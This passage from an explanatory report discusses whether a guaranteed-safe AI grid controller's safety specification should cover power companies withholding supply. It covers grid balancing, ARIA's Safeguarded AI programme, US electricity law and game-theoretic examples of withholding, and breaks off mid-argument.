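# Should a Safety Specification for Grid Control Cover Market Manipulation?

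## How grids are balanced and what a guaranteed-safe controller would prove

Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to deploy an AI system only after someone has checked a mathematical proof that the system will stay within written limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced and defined the term, and electricity grids have been among the suggested first uses almost from the start. A grid controller of this kind would need a written statement of what counts as safe. Engineers can set limits on voltage and frequency without much argument, but it is harder to say whether the statement should also cover power companies that hold back supply to raise the price. The answer depends on how a grid stays in balance, what the operator knows about supply, and what the proof would establish.

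### Balance, frequency and reserves

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it, plus a few per cent to cover losses on the way. A system operator keeps supply and demand balanced, minute by minute, by telling each plant how much to produce. These instructions are called dispatch. In California, the system operator is the Independent System Operator, or ISO.

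Frequency shows how well the operator is doing. Most electricity still comes from rotating machines, which in North America turn in step at a speed that gives 60 hertz, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* notes. (European machines give 50.) When customers draw more than the turbines put in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning rotors. The rotors slow down and the frequency drops across the whole grid. With too much supply they speed up. To a first approximation,

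$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2HS}\,(P_{\text{supply}} - P_{\text{demand}})$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the combined rating of the connected machines, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which their stored rotation could supply that full rating. Take machines rated at 30,000 megawatts (MW) in all, with $H$ at 4 seconds, and suppose that a 1,000 MW plant fails. The frequency starts to fall at 0.25 hertz per second. On North American grids, automatic relays usually begin to cut off customers somewhere between 59 and 59.5 hertz. If nothing else responded, that would leave two to four seconds.

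Grid operators pay for reserve, meaning generating capacity that stands ready to replace a sudden loss of supply. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes the fastest kind, "spinning reserves", which are plants that run all the time at part of their capacity so that they can raise output at once. Governors on these machines react to a falling frequency within seconds. Over the next few minutes, the operator's automatic signals bring the frequency back to normal, and slower plants then start up and free the fast ones for the next failure. Dalrymple puts the balancing costs of the UK's National Grid at over £3 billion a year. He adds that operators have no detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready as a precaution, even when renewable power is abundant. He bases much of his case for AI on the grid on this waste.

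When reserve runs out, the remaining option is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the grid in balance for the rest. Relays do this automatically once the frequency has fallen far enough. Operators also order it earlier, when reserve is so low that losing one more large plant could bring the frequency down. They usually rotate the cuts from area to area so that nobody is without power for long, which is called a rolling blackout.

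### Operating security and adequacy

A rolling blackout can therefore happen on a grid whose frequency never leaves its normal band. Engineers keep two properties apart for this reason.

Operating security means keeping frequency, voltage and line loading within limits to prevent uncontrolled collapse. The usual test, called N-1, is whether the grid can lose any single line or plant without overloading what is left. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) explains that a full power-flow calculation for every credible outage takes too long to repeat after every control action, so operators screen the outages with a faster linear approximation and run the full calculation only for those that look dangerous.

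Adequacy means having enough supply to serve all customers without load shedding.

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a failure of operating security. The system collapsed, transport networks stopped, and at least eight people died, according to Dalrymple. In California's rolling blackouts of 2000–2001, which were a failure of adequacy, the operator deliberately cut customers off to keep a power shortage from collapsing the system. People still dispute how much of that shortage plant owners had created.

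The two properties can conflict, because an operator short of supply can nearly always protect operating security by disconnecting customers. A controller that switched off half a city every evening, gradually and with good warning, could hold the frequency at 60 hertz throughout. It would satisfy a safety specification that covered only frequency, voltage and line loading.

### What the operator knows about supply

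In regions with a wholesale electricity market, the operator does not own the plants and cannot inspect them from the control room, so it relies on what their owners submit. For each hour or shorter interval, an owner offers a number of megawatts at a price and declares how much of the plant is available. If an owner reports a boiler leak, the dispatch software treats the plant as unavailable. The operator ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts enough to cover expected demand and reserve, with adjustments where a line would overload. In most such markets, the most expensive offer the operator needs sets the price for everyone.

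Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns a 500 MW gas plant that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run, along with 2,000 MW of other plants. The market price would be $80 per megawatt-hour with the gas plant running, but $120 with it idle, because the operator would have to accept more expensive offers. Idling the plant costs the company $15,000 an hour in lost margin (500 × $30) and earns it an extra $80,000 an hour on the power it sells from its other plants (2,000 × $40).

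The company can idle the plant in two ways. Physical withholding means not offering or not running a plant that could run, either by declaring an outage that the plant's condition doesn't justify or by submitting no offer. Economic withholding means offering the plant at a price so far above its cost, perhaps $900 here, that the operator is unlikely to use it.

On an ordinary afternoon both have the same effect on the price. In a shortage they part ways. The operator can still accept the $900 offer, and customers pay a great deal but keep their power. It can't call on a plant that the owner has declared out of service. (Even the $900 offer is no help if the plant needs twelve hours to warm up and nobody ordered the start the day before.)

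Outsiders find either practice hard to recognise. A reported boiler leak may be real, and a high offer may reflect expensive gas or a permit that limits the plant's running hours each year, leading the owner to save them for a worse day. In each case, control room operators see the same 500 MW missing.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition has three parts. A world model mathematically describes the AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. For a grid, it would include the power flow equations, the behaviour of the machines, how equipment fails and the errors in demand forecasts. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof can establish a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation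 instead of certainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode the risks that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. For a grid, these would include how many hours of blackout a year people will tolerate, which engineers should not decide alone. They also require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system *and its environment* relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible.

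An over-approximate model includes everything that could really happen and, if necessary, some things that couldn't. If a plant might lose up to 500 MW, the model includes any loss from zero to 500 MW, or to 600 MW for extra margin. A proof that covers all of those cases covers the real one. But the more cases the model includes, the more reserve the controller must carry, and past some point no controller can satisfy the specification.

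Much also depends on what counts as "relevant". The guaranteed-safe approach doesn't require a complete model of the world, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For a grid, whoever writes the specification therefore also decides how much of the electricity market belongs in the model. If the specification only requires that no line overheat after a switching action, the model can treat the present output of every plant as given. If it requires that customers keep their supply through tomorrow evening, the model must also cover what plant owners decide to offer, since the supply depends on those decisions.

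Plant owners are people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against every one. For a plant owner, the set might be every offer from zero to full capacity, so the modeller would not have to guess at motives. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a modeller can combine rigorous models of a system's machinery with weaker models of how it interacts with society.

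They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. Level 9, for example, is a sound bound on the probability of failure. Even that guarantee is relative to the world model, and they give a simple calculation of how model errors weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a controller proven safe over $n$ steps should meet its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If a grid controller acts every five minutes and $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 97 per cent after a day and about 42 per cent after thirty days. The true probability may be far higher, but the calculation shows how heavily the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

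The proof's environment assumption is what it takes for granted about things the controller can't control, such as the amount of supply that owners will offer.

### ARIA's programme and the grid

The main attempt to turn these ideas into working systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). His list of possible early demonstrations began with balancing electricity grids and also included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. He later named real-time power dispatch as one of the tasks under consideration.

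Dalrymple also set out criteria for a good first application. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, so that the difficulty lies in the number of parts involved; chance disturbances should not overwhelm the predictions; and an existing controller should provide a baseline. Power flow meets these criteria better than a generating company's bidding strategy does, though Dalrymple doesn't discuss bidding. For the duration of the programme, he wanted specifications to concentrate on harm "caused from within the system itself". Whether that includes market manipulation depends on whether a power company counts as part of the system, which is unclear.

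His 2025 essay gives two examples of requirements that experts would translate into mathematics: never let voltage drop below some level X, and always maintain Y minutes of backup power. In symbols, with $V_i(t)$ the voltage at point $i$ of the network, $E(t)$ the energy in reserve and $D(t)$ the demand that it would have to serve, one could write them as

$$V_i(t) \ge X \ \text{ for all } i, t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{E(t)}{D(t)} \ge Y \ \text{ for all } t.$$

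Dalrymple presents the voltage floor and the minutes of backup power together as physical constraints, but they depend on different things. The voltage floor is a matter of operating security, and a controller with enough equipment and the power to shed load can usually defend it. The minutes of backup power depend on which plants and batteries are available. In a market, their owners influence that availability, so meeting this requirement depends partly on whether they withhold capacity.

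He adds that the guarantee holds only if conditions on the grid are consistent with the model, and that operators should keep checking this while the controller runs.

The programme has since moved away from the grid. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first round of applications and planned a second round of £8.4 million. One grid project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, set out to build test problems and a software platform for coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its researchers say that system operators don't adopt the learning methods the project studies because those methods lack safety guarantees. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that the programme would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. His leading idea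 for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

In May 2026 his successor as director, Ammann, published a new thesis under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*, that made cybersecurity the initial focus and left energy for later, as the tools mature. She also warned that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Her alternative is a "neural certificate", a compact mathematical object that an AI system finds by training and that a small, trusted program can check. The programme ends in 2027. ARIA's web page for it, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still lists grid balancing among the possible demonstrations, but also says that the second round for physical applications will not go ahead.

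No one appears to have put a controller with a proof of this kind in charge of a grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists maintenance planning and demand forecasting as other uses. An expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*, reports that Dubai's utility claims to have an AI controller running gas turbines autonomously, but the claim covers only one power complex and does not include a proof.

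Manoharan, who works at the Electric Power Research Institute, comes closer to a certificate for the grid itself. His method takes any action a controller proposes, calculates the effects of a random sample of possible outages in full, and uses the results to decide which of the others it can safely skip. This gives the operator a statistical limit on the share of skipped outages that would overload a line. His method stayed within its limit on all three test networks. With screening rules calibrated on past data, between 50 and 86 per cent of the skipped outages were violations on two of the three networks, against a permitted 15 per cent. These were public test networks, and he left trained AI controllers for later work. The certificate covers line overloads but not voltage. It also takes each plant's output as given, so the result would be the same whether a missing plant had broken down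 or its owner had held it back.

### The question

If someone builds the full controller, its safety proof will assume something about how much power owners offer, and an owner who withholds power can make that assumption false. Hardly anyone has directly argued whether the safety specification should deal with this. Control engineers, market economists and AI researchers have each written about part of the question, so this report has to infer much of each position from their documents.

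One answer is to certify only physical limits. The controller would keep frequency, voltage and line loading within safe ranges, shedding load if necessary. Regulators, who can investigate motives and impose penalties, would handle market abuse.

Another option is for the specification to cover strategic behaviour. On this view, a company that gains from a shortage is a foreseeable part of the controller's environment, and a proof that leaves it out guarantees less than customers would assume.

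The remaining option is a specification that requires the grid to withstand the loss of a given number of megawatts, whatever the cause. The proof would then hold whether a plant's boiler had burst or the owner had falsely reported that it had in order to profit.

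## The case for certifying physical limits only

A defender of a purely physical safety specification could draw on the literature on guaranteed-safe AI, American electricity law, and the rules of the organisation that writes reliability standards for North American grids. They would probably start by arguing that it is much easier to measure a physical limit than to judge a motive.

### Measuring limits and judging conduct

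The list of physical limits is short. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets and grid reliability, describes them in its *Reliability Primer* (2024). Lines and transformers have thermal limits because current heats them. Voltage has to stay within a range because it can start to collapse uncontrollably if it drops too far, and can break through insulation and cause dangerous arcs if it rises too far. Stability limits cap how much power operators may send over the lines, so that the machines on the grid stay in step with one another after a fault.

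All of these are numbers. Instruments report many of them every few seconds, and software calculates the others from well-established equations that don't depend on who owns the plants.

Withholding is much harder to identify. Even with a company's full records, two competent economists can disagree about what a plant's fuel or permitted running hours would have been worth on another day. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the word "harm". If a specification forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice, the world model has to be very detailed, because the effect of advice depends on many facts. Some cases also remain disputable even when the facts are known. They don't discuss market manipulation, but a specification that forbade it would have the same two problems.

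Unlike power flows, market conduct also adapts to the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without its test driver stepping in. An estimate that it fails less than once in a million miles could stop being valid if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got used to them. Electricity traders have a much stronger incentive than drivers to study how a machine behaves. If a controller used a fixed test for suspicious offers, companies would learn to make offers that just passed it.

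Physical limits can be treated much more rigorously than market behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, and a level 4 model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. That is at least conceivable for wires and rotors, but not for the behaviour of plant owners. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. A grid controller can meet physical limits by shedding load, but it can't ensure that no company withholds supply, because dispatch instructions don't control what owners choose to offer.

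### Why the operator may not need the motive

Suppose an owner reports a boiler leak at a 500 MW plant on a hot afternoon, and there is some reason to doubt the report. If the controller counts the plant as available and the leak is real, the grid has 500 MW less reserve than the controller calculated, and the next failure could bring the frequency down. If the controller instead accepts a false report, it buys expensive replacement power or, at worst, sheds load that it could have served, but the grid stays up.

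For operating security, the controller should plan as if a plant reported broken is broken, whether or not the report is true, and leave someone else to investigate later. This seems to me the best argument for certifying physical limits only, because it would hold even if the controller were quite good at detecting lies.

Judging the owner would also turn the operator into a kind of regulator. Manipulation law generally requires proof of intent. Investigators can demand maintenance logs and question staff, and the owner can answer the accusation. A controller that issues instructions every five minutes cannot gather this evidence, hear the owner's response or establish intent. Operators also rely on owners to report faults promptly. If reporting a leak counted against the company, its staff might keep a damaged plant running, and the plant could then fail without warning.

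### What a proof about limits looks like

Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design. Their examples include proofs that robots will avoid collisions with high probability and that drones will stay within a safe region. ARIA's founding thesis lists several kinds of certificate that could support such proofs. For one of them, the barrier certificate, the engineer draws a boundary around the safe states and shows that nothing in the surroundings can push the system across it, so a system that starts inside stays inside.

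Take the grid from the earlier frequency example, where each missing megawatt lowers the frequency by 0.00025 hertz per second. Let $x$ be the deviation from 60 hertz and $L$ the supply that the grid has suddenly lost, in megawatts. Suppose that batteries add 3,000 MW for every hertz of decline, up to a maximum of 1,500 MW. While the frequency is below normal,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.00025\,\bigl(\min(-3000x,\ 1500) - L\bigr)$$

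The aim is to keep the frequency at or above 59.5 hertz, so the boundary is $x = -0.5$. At that point the batteries supply 1,500 MW. If $L$ is no more than 1,500 MW, the right-hand side is zero or positive, and the frequency can't fall any further. This calculation covers every loss from zero to 1,500 MW, whatever its cause, including losses that nobody has simulated. For example, if a 1,000 MW plant fails, the frequency settles at about 59.67 hertz.

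Real grids are much harder to certify because batteries and turbines take time to respond, voltage differs from place to place, and a neural network may be choosing the actions. Manoharan's screening method covers only line overloads, and he hasn't yet applied it to trained AI controllers. ARIA originally planned for the machine-learning part of its programme to demonstrate a learned controller with verifiable safety bounds in simulation. Defenders of certifying only physical limits can fairly say that engineers should finish the physical proof before anyone adds a theory of how companies bid.

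### The precedent in American law

Congress has already separated reliability from market manipulation. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, passed four years after California's blackouts, added a section on each to the Federal Power Act.

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. § 824o) defines "reliable operation" as running the parts of the bulk-power system within "thermal, voltage, and stability limits" so that a sudden disturbance or unanticipated equipment failure doesn't cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. (The bulk-power system is the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, excluding local distribution lines.) An engineer could turn most of the definition of reliable operation into a safety specification. It doesn't mention prices or whether customers receive power.

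Congress deliberately left adequacy out of the reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those standards and FERC approves them. Section 215 requires NERC to assess adequacy periodically, but neither body may set or enforce standards for it, or order anyone to build new plants or lines. The states keep their own powers over adequacy. FERC's staff write that Congress "did not 'outlaw' blackouts" and that nobody can guarantee there won't be any.

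Section 222, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 825*, bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling electricity or transmission services under the Commission's jurisdiction. Those words have the same meaning as in securities law. Section 221 bans knowingly false reports to a federal agency about wholesale electricity prices or the availability of transmission capacity, where the aim is to distort the agency's data. A false report of a boiler leak to a system operator wouldn't fit that wording, so a case would have to rest on section 222 or another rule.

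This division is a precedent for certifying physical limits only, and it has lasted for two decades. But it supports that position less than a defender might want. The same Commission oversees both sections, and the reliability standards bind plant owners as well as operators. Congress also included one kind of deliberate harm in the definition of reliable operation. Its list of sudden disturbances includes cybersecurity incidents, which the U.S. Code defines to include malicious acts that disrupt the grid's control devices and communication networks. An operator has to be ready for such an attack without knowing who is behind it. The law therefore covers sudden events that threaten the system's stability, whether accidental or intentional. An owner who declares a plant out of service the day before a heatwave probably doesn't cause such an event.

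Congress also left out adequacy because it was dividing authority between the federal government and the states, a reason that has little to do with mathematics. Someone writing a specification for a controller doesn't face that constraint, and unserved demand is as easy to measure as voltage.

### Neutrality between market participants

NERC's *Market Principles* limit how far reliability standards may reach into markets. Each standard must achieve its reliability objective without undue restrictions or adverse effects on competitive markets. It may not give any market participant an unfair competitive advantage, mandate or prohibit a particular market structure, rule out market solutions as a way of complying, or require companies to publish commercially sensitive information.

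Applied to a controller, these principles favour physical limits. A controller that works only from physical limits would treat two identical 500 MW plants alike, even if regulators had once fined the owner of one. If it gave less weight to offers from companies flagged as suspect, it would shift sales to their rivals, and a mistaken suspicion would cost an honest company money. The company might also have to hand over its fuel contracts to clear itself. NERC wrote the principles for standards, not AI systems, so this is an analogy, but the concern about favouring one seller over another is the same.

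Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the principles when the reliability body for Texas wrote them into its own procedures. In *competitive electricity markets ≠ reliability*, he argued that no facts or statute support the claim that reliability standards must accommodate competitive markets, and that such markets often erode reliability. He is partly right about the statute. Section 215 doesn't require standards to accommodate markets, but it does require them to be "not unduly discriminatory or preferential". It also requires the Commission to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but not to defer to it on competition. These provisions are enough to support neutrality between sellers, but they don't imply that engineers should ignore a shortage because a seller caused it.

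### The guarantee in symbols

A guarantee for a controlled grid has the form

$$\forall e \in E:\quad G_C(e) \models \varphi$$

Here $e$ is one complete course of events that the controller cannot control, including the weather, customers' demand, equipment failures and the offers that plant owners submit. The environment assumption $E$ is the set of all courses of events that the proof allows for. $G_C(e)$ is what happens on the grid when the controller $C$ meets those events, $\varphi$ is the safety specification, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The controlled grid satisfies $\varphi$ for every course of events in $E$. In the battery example, $E$ allows losses of up to 1,500 MW, and $\varphi$ requires the frequency to stay at or above 59.5 hertz.

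ARIA's founding thesis describes a probabilistic version, in which a precondition at one time implies that the probability of some later outcome lies within a certain range. With probabilities, it is easy to see why a defender prefers a narrow scope. If the proof shows that $\varphi$ fails with probability at most $\delta$ as long as events stay within $E$, then

$$P(\varphi \text{ fails}) \le \delta + P(e \notin E)$$

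Dalrymple points to nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose that a grid proof achieves the same figure for $\delta$, but that $E$ includes a claim about owners' offers that has a 5 per cent chance of being false in any year. The overall bound is then 5.01 per cent, so making $\delta$ this small has hardly lowered it. If $\varphi$ contains only limits that the controller can enforce by shedding load, $E$ needs no claim about offers, and the bound stays close to 1 in 10,000 as long as the physical model is right.

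Now suppose that evening demand is 30,000 MW, the operator needs another 1,500 MW in reserve, and the region's plants could produce 33,000 MW. One plant owner withholds supply by falsely declaring 2,500 MW out of service, which leaves 30,500 MW. The guarantee can fail to cover this in two ways.

**The withheld supply may fall outside $E$.** Suppose $\varphi$ requires the controller to serve all customers and keep full reserve. The proof must then assume in $E$ that owners will offer at least 31,500 MW. This evening they have offered only 30,500 MW, which is outside $E$, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. With 500 MW of reserve and some luck, the controller might still cope, but nobody has proved that it will.

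Engineers might not notice how weak such an assumption is, because they usually build $E$ from equipment failures. FERC's staff note that operators sometimes plan for losing two lines at once if the lines share a structure that a single lightning strike could hit. Four plants in different counties share no structure, so an engineer would treat their simultaneous failure as extremely unlikely, even though someone who owned all four could shut them down with one decision.

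If $\varphi$ instead states only operating security, including enough reserve to survive the next failure, then $E$ can include any offers at all, down to zero. When generators offer 30,500 MW, the controller sets aside 1,500 MW as reserve and has 29,000 MW left for customers, so it sheds 1,000 MW of load, equal to 400,000 homes at 2.5 kilowatts each. The proof still holds, and the rolling blackout satisfies $\varphi$, because the operator cuts customers off to keep frequency, voltage and line loading within their limits.

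ARIA's founding thesis could be used to defend this outcome. One of its sample specifications limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the controller had done nothing here, the next plant failure might have brought down the whole grid, and the 400,000 homes would have lost power along with everyone else. The controller may well pass that test. But the test is about whether the controller is responsible for the harm, and customers who hear that a grid is "provably safe" will probably expect their lights to stay on.

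Even a better controller would have to cut somebody's power when the available supply is below demand. Any true guarantee therefore has to exclude such an evening from $E$ or permit the cuts in $\varphi$.

Most withholding doesn't leave the operator short of power. If the owner had held back 500 MW, the operator would still have had enough for demand and reserve, and only the price would have risen. Economic withholding also affects only the price, as long as $E$ counts megawatts at any price and the plant can start in time. The defender answers that overcharging isn't a safety failure, and that regulators can order refunds for it, which they can't do in the same way for a blackout.

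### Adding unserved demand

The obvious repair is to put unserved demand into the specification. Let $U(t)$ be the demand, in megawatts, that the operator fails to serve at time $t$. The new specification requires operating security and also limits the total energy that customers go without over a year:

$$\varphi' = \varphi_{\text{security}} \ \wedge\ \int_{\text{year}} U(t)\,dt \le \bar{U}$$

The limit $\bar{U}$ is a political choice. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more detailed alternative, the societal risk curve, which sets how often a society will accept harmful events of each size. A region might accept a 1,000 MW cut once in ten years and a 10,000 MW cut once in a century.

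The defender would then publish $E$, so that everyone could see how much supply the guarantee assumes. This fits the approach, since Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Operators could also check during operation whether $E$ still holds.

Two guarantees would work better than one. Under ARIA's plan, a controller would have a backup policy to switch to when it can't verify its usual one. The backup would perform less well but stay safe in a wider range of situations. On a grid, load shedding could play that part:

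$$\forall e \in E_{\text{wide}}:\ G_C(e) \models \varphi_{\text{security}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall e \in E_{\text{supply}}:\ G_C(e) \models \varphi'$$

Under the wide assumption, owners may make any offers, and the controller guarantees only that the grid won't collapse. Under the narrower assumption, owners offer enough supply, and the controller also guarantees service. If a company withholds 2,500 MW, the service guarantee lapses, but the guarantee against collapse still holds. This is probably the best version of the physical position, because every quantity is still physical and the controller never has to assess anyone's motives.

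This argument requires the defender to concede a good deal, though. Unserved demand belongs to adequacy, which Congress kept out of the federal reliability standards, so the defender can no longer rely on section 215 for the whole specification. And although $E_{\text{supply}}$ is a statement about megawatts, its truth depends on what companies decide to do. Someone has to estimate how often it will be false. Equipment records aren't enough for that estimate, because withholding tends to be most profitable when supply is already tight, which is also when customers most need the guarantee. An estimate that treated plant outages as independent random events would be too low.

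Publishing $E$ also has a drawback. In the example, the region has 33,000 MW of plants and the proof needs 31,500, so any company with more than 1,500 MW can work out that it could void the second guarantee on its own by withholding plants. Publishing only regional totals would respect NERC's rule on commercially sensitive information, but a large owner needs only those totals for this calculation. The controller can't make the company offer its plants. Whether customers get the service that $\varphi'$ describes would therefore depend on regulators preventing the withholding before that evening, since a penalty afterwards can't restore the power.

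## The case for covering strategic behaviour

Owners decide how much supply to offer largely based on profit. Profit is therefore relevant to any specification that limits unserved demand, and Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover whatever is relevant to the specification.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about a grid controller, so it is a reconstruction from that one criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that companies will often deploy AI in adversarial settings, where people or other AI systems actively try to break its safety measures, and that testing alone is unlikely to be adequate there. A power company that withholds supply is a milder case, because it only wants a higher price and isn't trying to defeat the controller.

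### Two owners on one evening

In an invented example, evening demand is 30,000 MW and the region's plants can produce 34,000 MW. The operator wants 2,000 MW of reserve on top of demand. The price is $60 per megawatt-hour if owners offer at least 32,000 MW, and rises to a legal cap of $250 if they offer less. One company owns 4,500 MW of plants that cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run.

If the company offers all its capacity, it earns $10 on each megawatt-hour, or $45,000 an hour. If it withholds 2,100 MW, total offers fall to 31,900 MW and the price jumps. The company then earns $200 on each of its remaining 2,400 megawatt-hours, or $480,000 an hour. Every customer still has power, although the operator has slightly less reserve than it wants.

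Suppose a second company of the same size and cost does the same. Offers fall to 29,800 MW, and the operator has to cut off 200 MW of demand even if it uses up all its reserve. Neither company sought a blackout, and neither gained from it because the price was already at the cap.

The first company's hourly profit depends on both decisions:

| | Second company offers everything | Second company withholds 2,100 MW |
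|---|---|---|
| First company offers everything | $45,000 | $900,000 |
| First company withholds 2,100 MW | $480,000 | $480,000 |

Each company would most like the other to do the withholding, but neither sees the other's offers before the market closes.

The two companies' losses of 2,100 MW each aren't independent, because both companies read the same forecast of a tight evening and respond to the same price jump. An engineer who treated each loss as a breakdown with a one-in-1,000 chance might put the chance of losing both at one in a million, which would be too low.

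The example is simplified, but *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis* (Wolak, 2003) explains why real electricity markets are prone to the same problem. Wolak, an economist who chaired the market surveillance committee of California's ISO, notes that rival plants can't produce more than their capacity, and that congested lines keep distant plants from delivering more power. Customers have no reason to use less when the wholesale price rises if their retail price doesn't change with it. New plants take at least 18 to 24 months to build, so the opportunity to withhold supply can last for years.

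### Requiring owners to offer their plants

The simplest strategic specification is a rule on conduct, under which owners have to offer every plant that can run. This is a must-offer obligation. Let $a_j(t)$ be the megawatts that owner $j$'s plants could produce at time $t$, $o_j(t)$ the megawatts that the owner offers at or below the price cap, and $\tau_j$ a small tolerance:

$$o_j(t) \ge a_j(t) - \tau_j \quad \text{for all } j, t$$

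If both companies in the example obeyed this rule, the price would stay at $60 and nobody would lose power. But in an operator's proof, the rule would be part of the environment assumption, and the controller could only watch for violations and alert someone with the authority to act.

A defender of physical limits would again point to the need to prove intent. FERC's 2006 anti-manipulation rule, issued under section 222 of the Federal Power Act, covers fraud and deceit in connection with electricity sales, and investigators must show that the seller acted intentionally, or at least recklessly.

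But the inequality above has no term for intent, and a specification doesn't have to copy the anti-manipulation rule. Another FERC rule requires sellers to give system operators accurate information. A seller who reports a boiler leak that doesn't exist breaks that rule whatever the motive, unless it took due care to avoid false reports.

The intent test also leaves a gap that a conduct rule would fill. If the two companies had no duty to offer all their plants, they deceived nobody by leaving some out, and it is hard to see what fraud an investigator could allege. Wolak described a related gap two years before Congress passed section 222. A company with FERC's permission to charge market prices could legally use all of its market power, its ability to raise prices by its own actions and profit from the increase. Yet the law did not allow consumers to be charged the resulting prices.

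The objection that outsiders can't observe $a_j(t)$ is harder to answer. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (Ilias and Reynolds, 2007) defines withholding without reference to motive. An owner withholds when it fails to produce from capacity that could have run at a cost below the market price. Suppose a plant costs $50 to run and its owner offers it at $100. At a market price of $75, the owner is withholding, because the operator would have accepted an offer at cost. At $150, the plant runs anyway, so the owner isn't withholding.

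This definition is clear, but applying it took a great deal of evidence. Ilias and Reynolds studied California's generators using detailed data on costs and constraints. The data became available only through litigation, in which they had testified for the state and its utilities. They published their study seven years after the events, while a controller has about five minutes to apply the definition.

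A specification about served demand needs less evidence. The operator can use a plant offered at $249, so the controller needs to know only whether the plant can run, not what it costs. That check can also be fairly coarse. In the example, owners would have to withhold more than 2,000 MW before the price moved, and more than 4,000 MW before anyone lost power. If inspections and surprise test starts kept each company's false outages below 900 MW, the two companies together could hide less than 1,800 MW. Inspectors could therefore miss quite a few false outages without putting customers at risk, although the margin would shrink with each additional owner who withheld.

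A conduct rule requires almost no assumptions about how owners behave, except that they will obey it, which depends on enforcement. Withholding earns each company an extra $435,000 an hour if the other offers everything. If inspectors catch one case in ten, a company that cares only about money won't comply unless the penalty exceeds $4.35 million for each hour of withholding.

### Making withholding unprofitable

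Another approach is to specify a property of incentives: withholding must not pay. Let $K$ be an owner's capacity, $w$ the amount it withholds, $c$ its running cost, and $Q$ the amount it has already sold at a fixed price. Let $P_0$ be the market price if it offers everything and $P_1$ the price if it withholds. Withholding pays when

$$(P_1 - P_0)(K - w - Q) > (P_0 - c)\,w$$

The left-hand side is the owner's extra revenue on power it hasn't already sold, and the right-hand side is the profit it gives up on the idle plants. With no advance sales, the company in the example gains 190 × 2,400, or $456,000, and gives up 10 × 2,100, or $21,000.

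Now suppose the company has sold 2,500 MW in advance. To raise the price on its own, it must withhold more than 2,000 MW, which leaves it less than 2,500 MW to deliver. It then has to buy the difference at $250, so it loses money at any running cost up to $60. A verifier can therefore cover the whole range of possible costs without finding out the true one, and auditors can check the contracts.

The two companies could still share the withholding, each holding back a little over 1,000 MW. To remove that incentive too, each would need to have sold about 3,500 MW in advance.

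Changing how the operator pays for power could also remove the incentive to withhold it. In a type of auction that grew out of William Vickrey's work in 1961, each seller receives what its presence saves everyone else, so its best strategy is to make honest offers. This could be very expensive on an evening when supply is tight. Without the company's 4,500 MW, the region would be 500 MW short. If losing power costs customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the company would receive over $5 million for the hour, more than ten times what it could earn by withholding.

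None of this requires evidence of intent, but the calculations assume that each owner maximises its own profit for the hour. A company with 2,500 MW of contracts might withhold supply at a loss this summer so that buyers agree to a higher price when the contracts come up for renewal. It might also have a trading arm that gains when prices rise. A modeller could add both effects to the inequality and require more contracts to allow for them, but the proof would still not cover any motive that nobody had thought of.

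### Checking every equilibrium

A specification could also leave owners free to choose their offers, and require an acceptable outcome whenever they all pursue their own interests. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. The requirement would be

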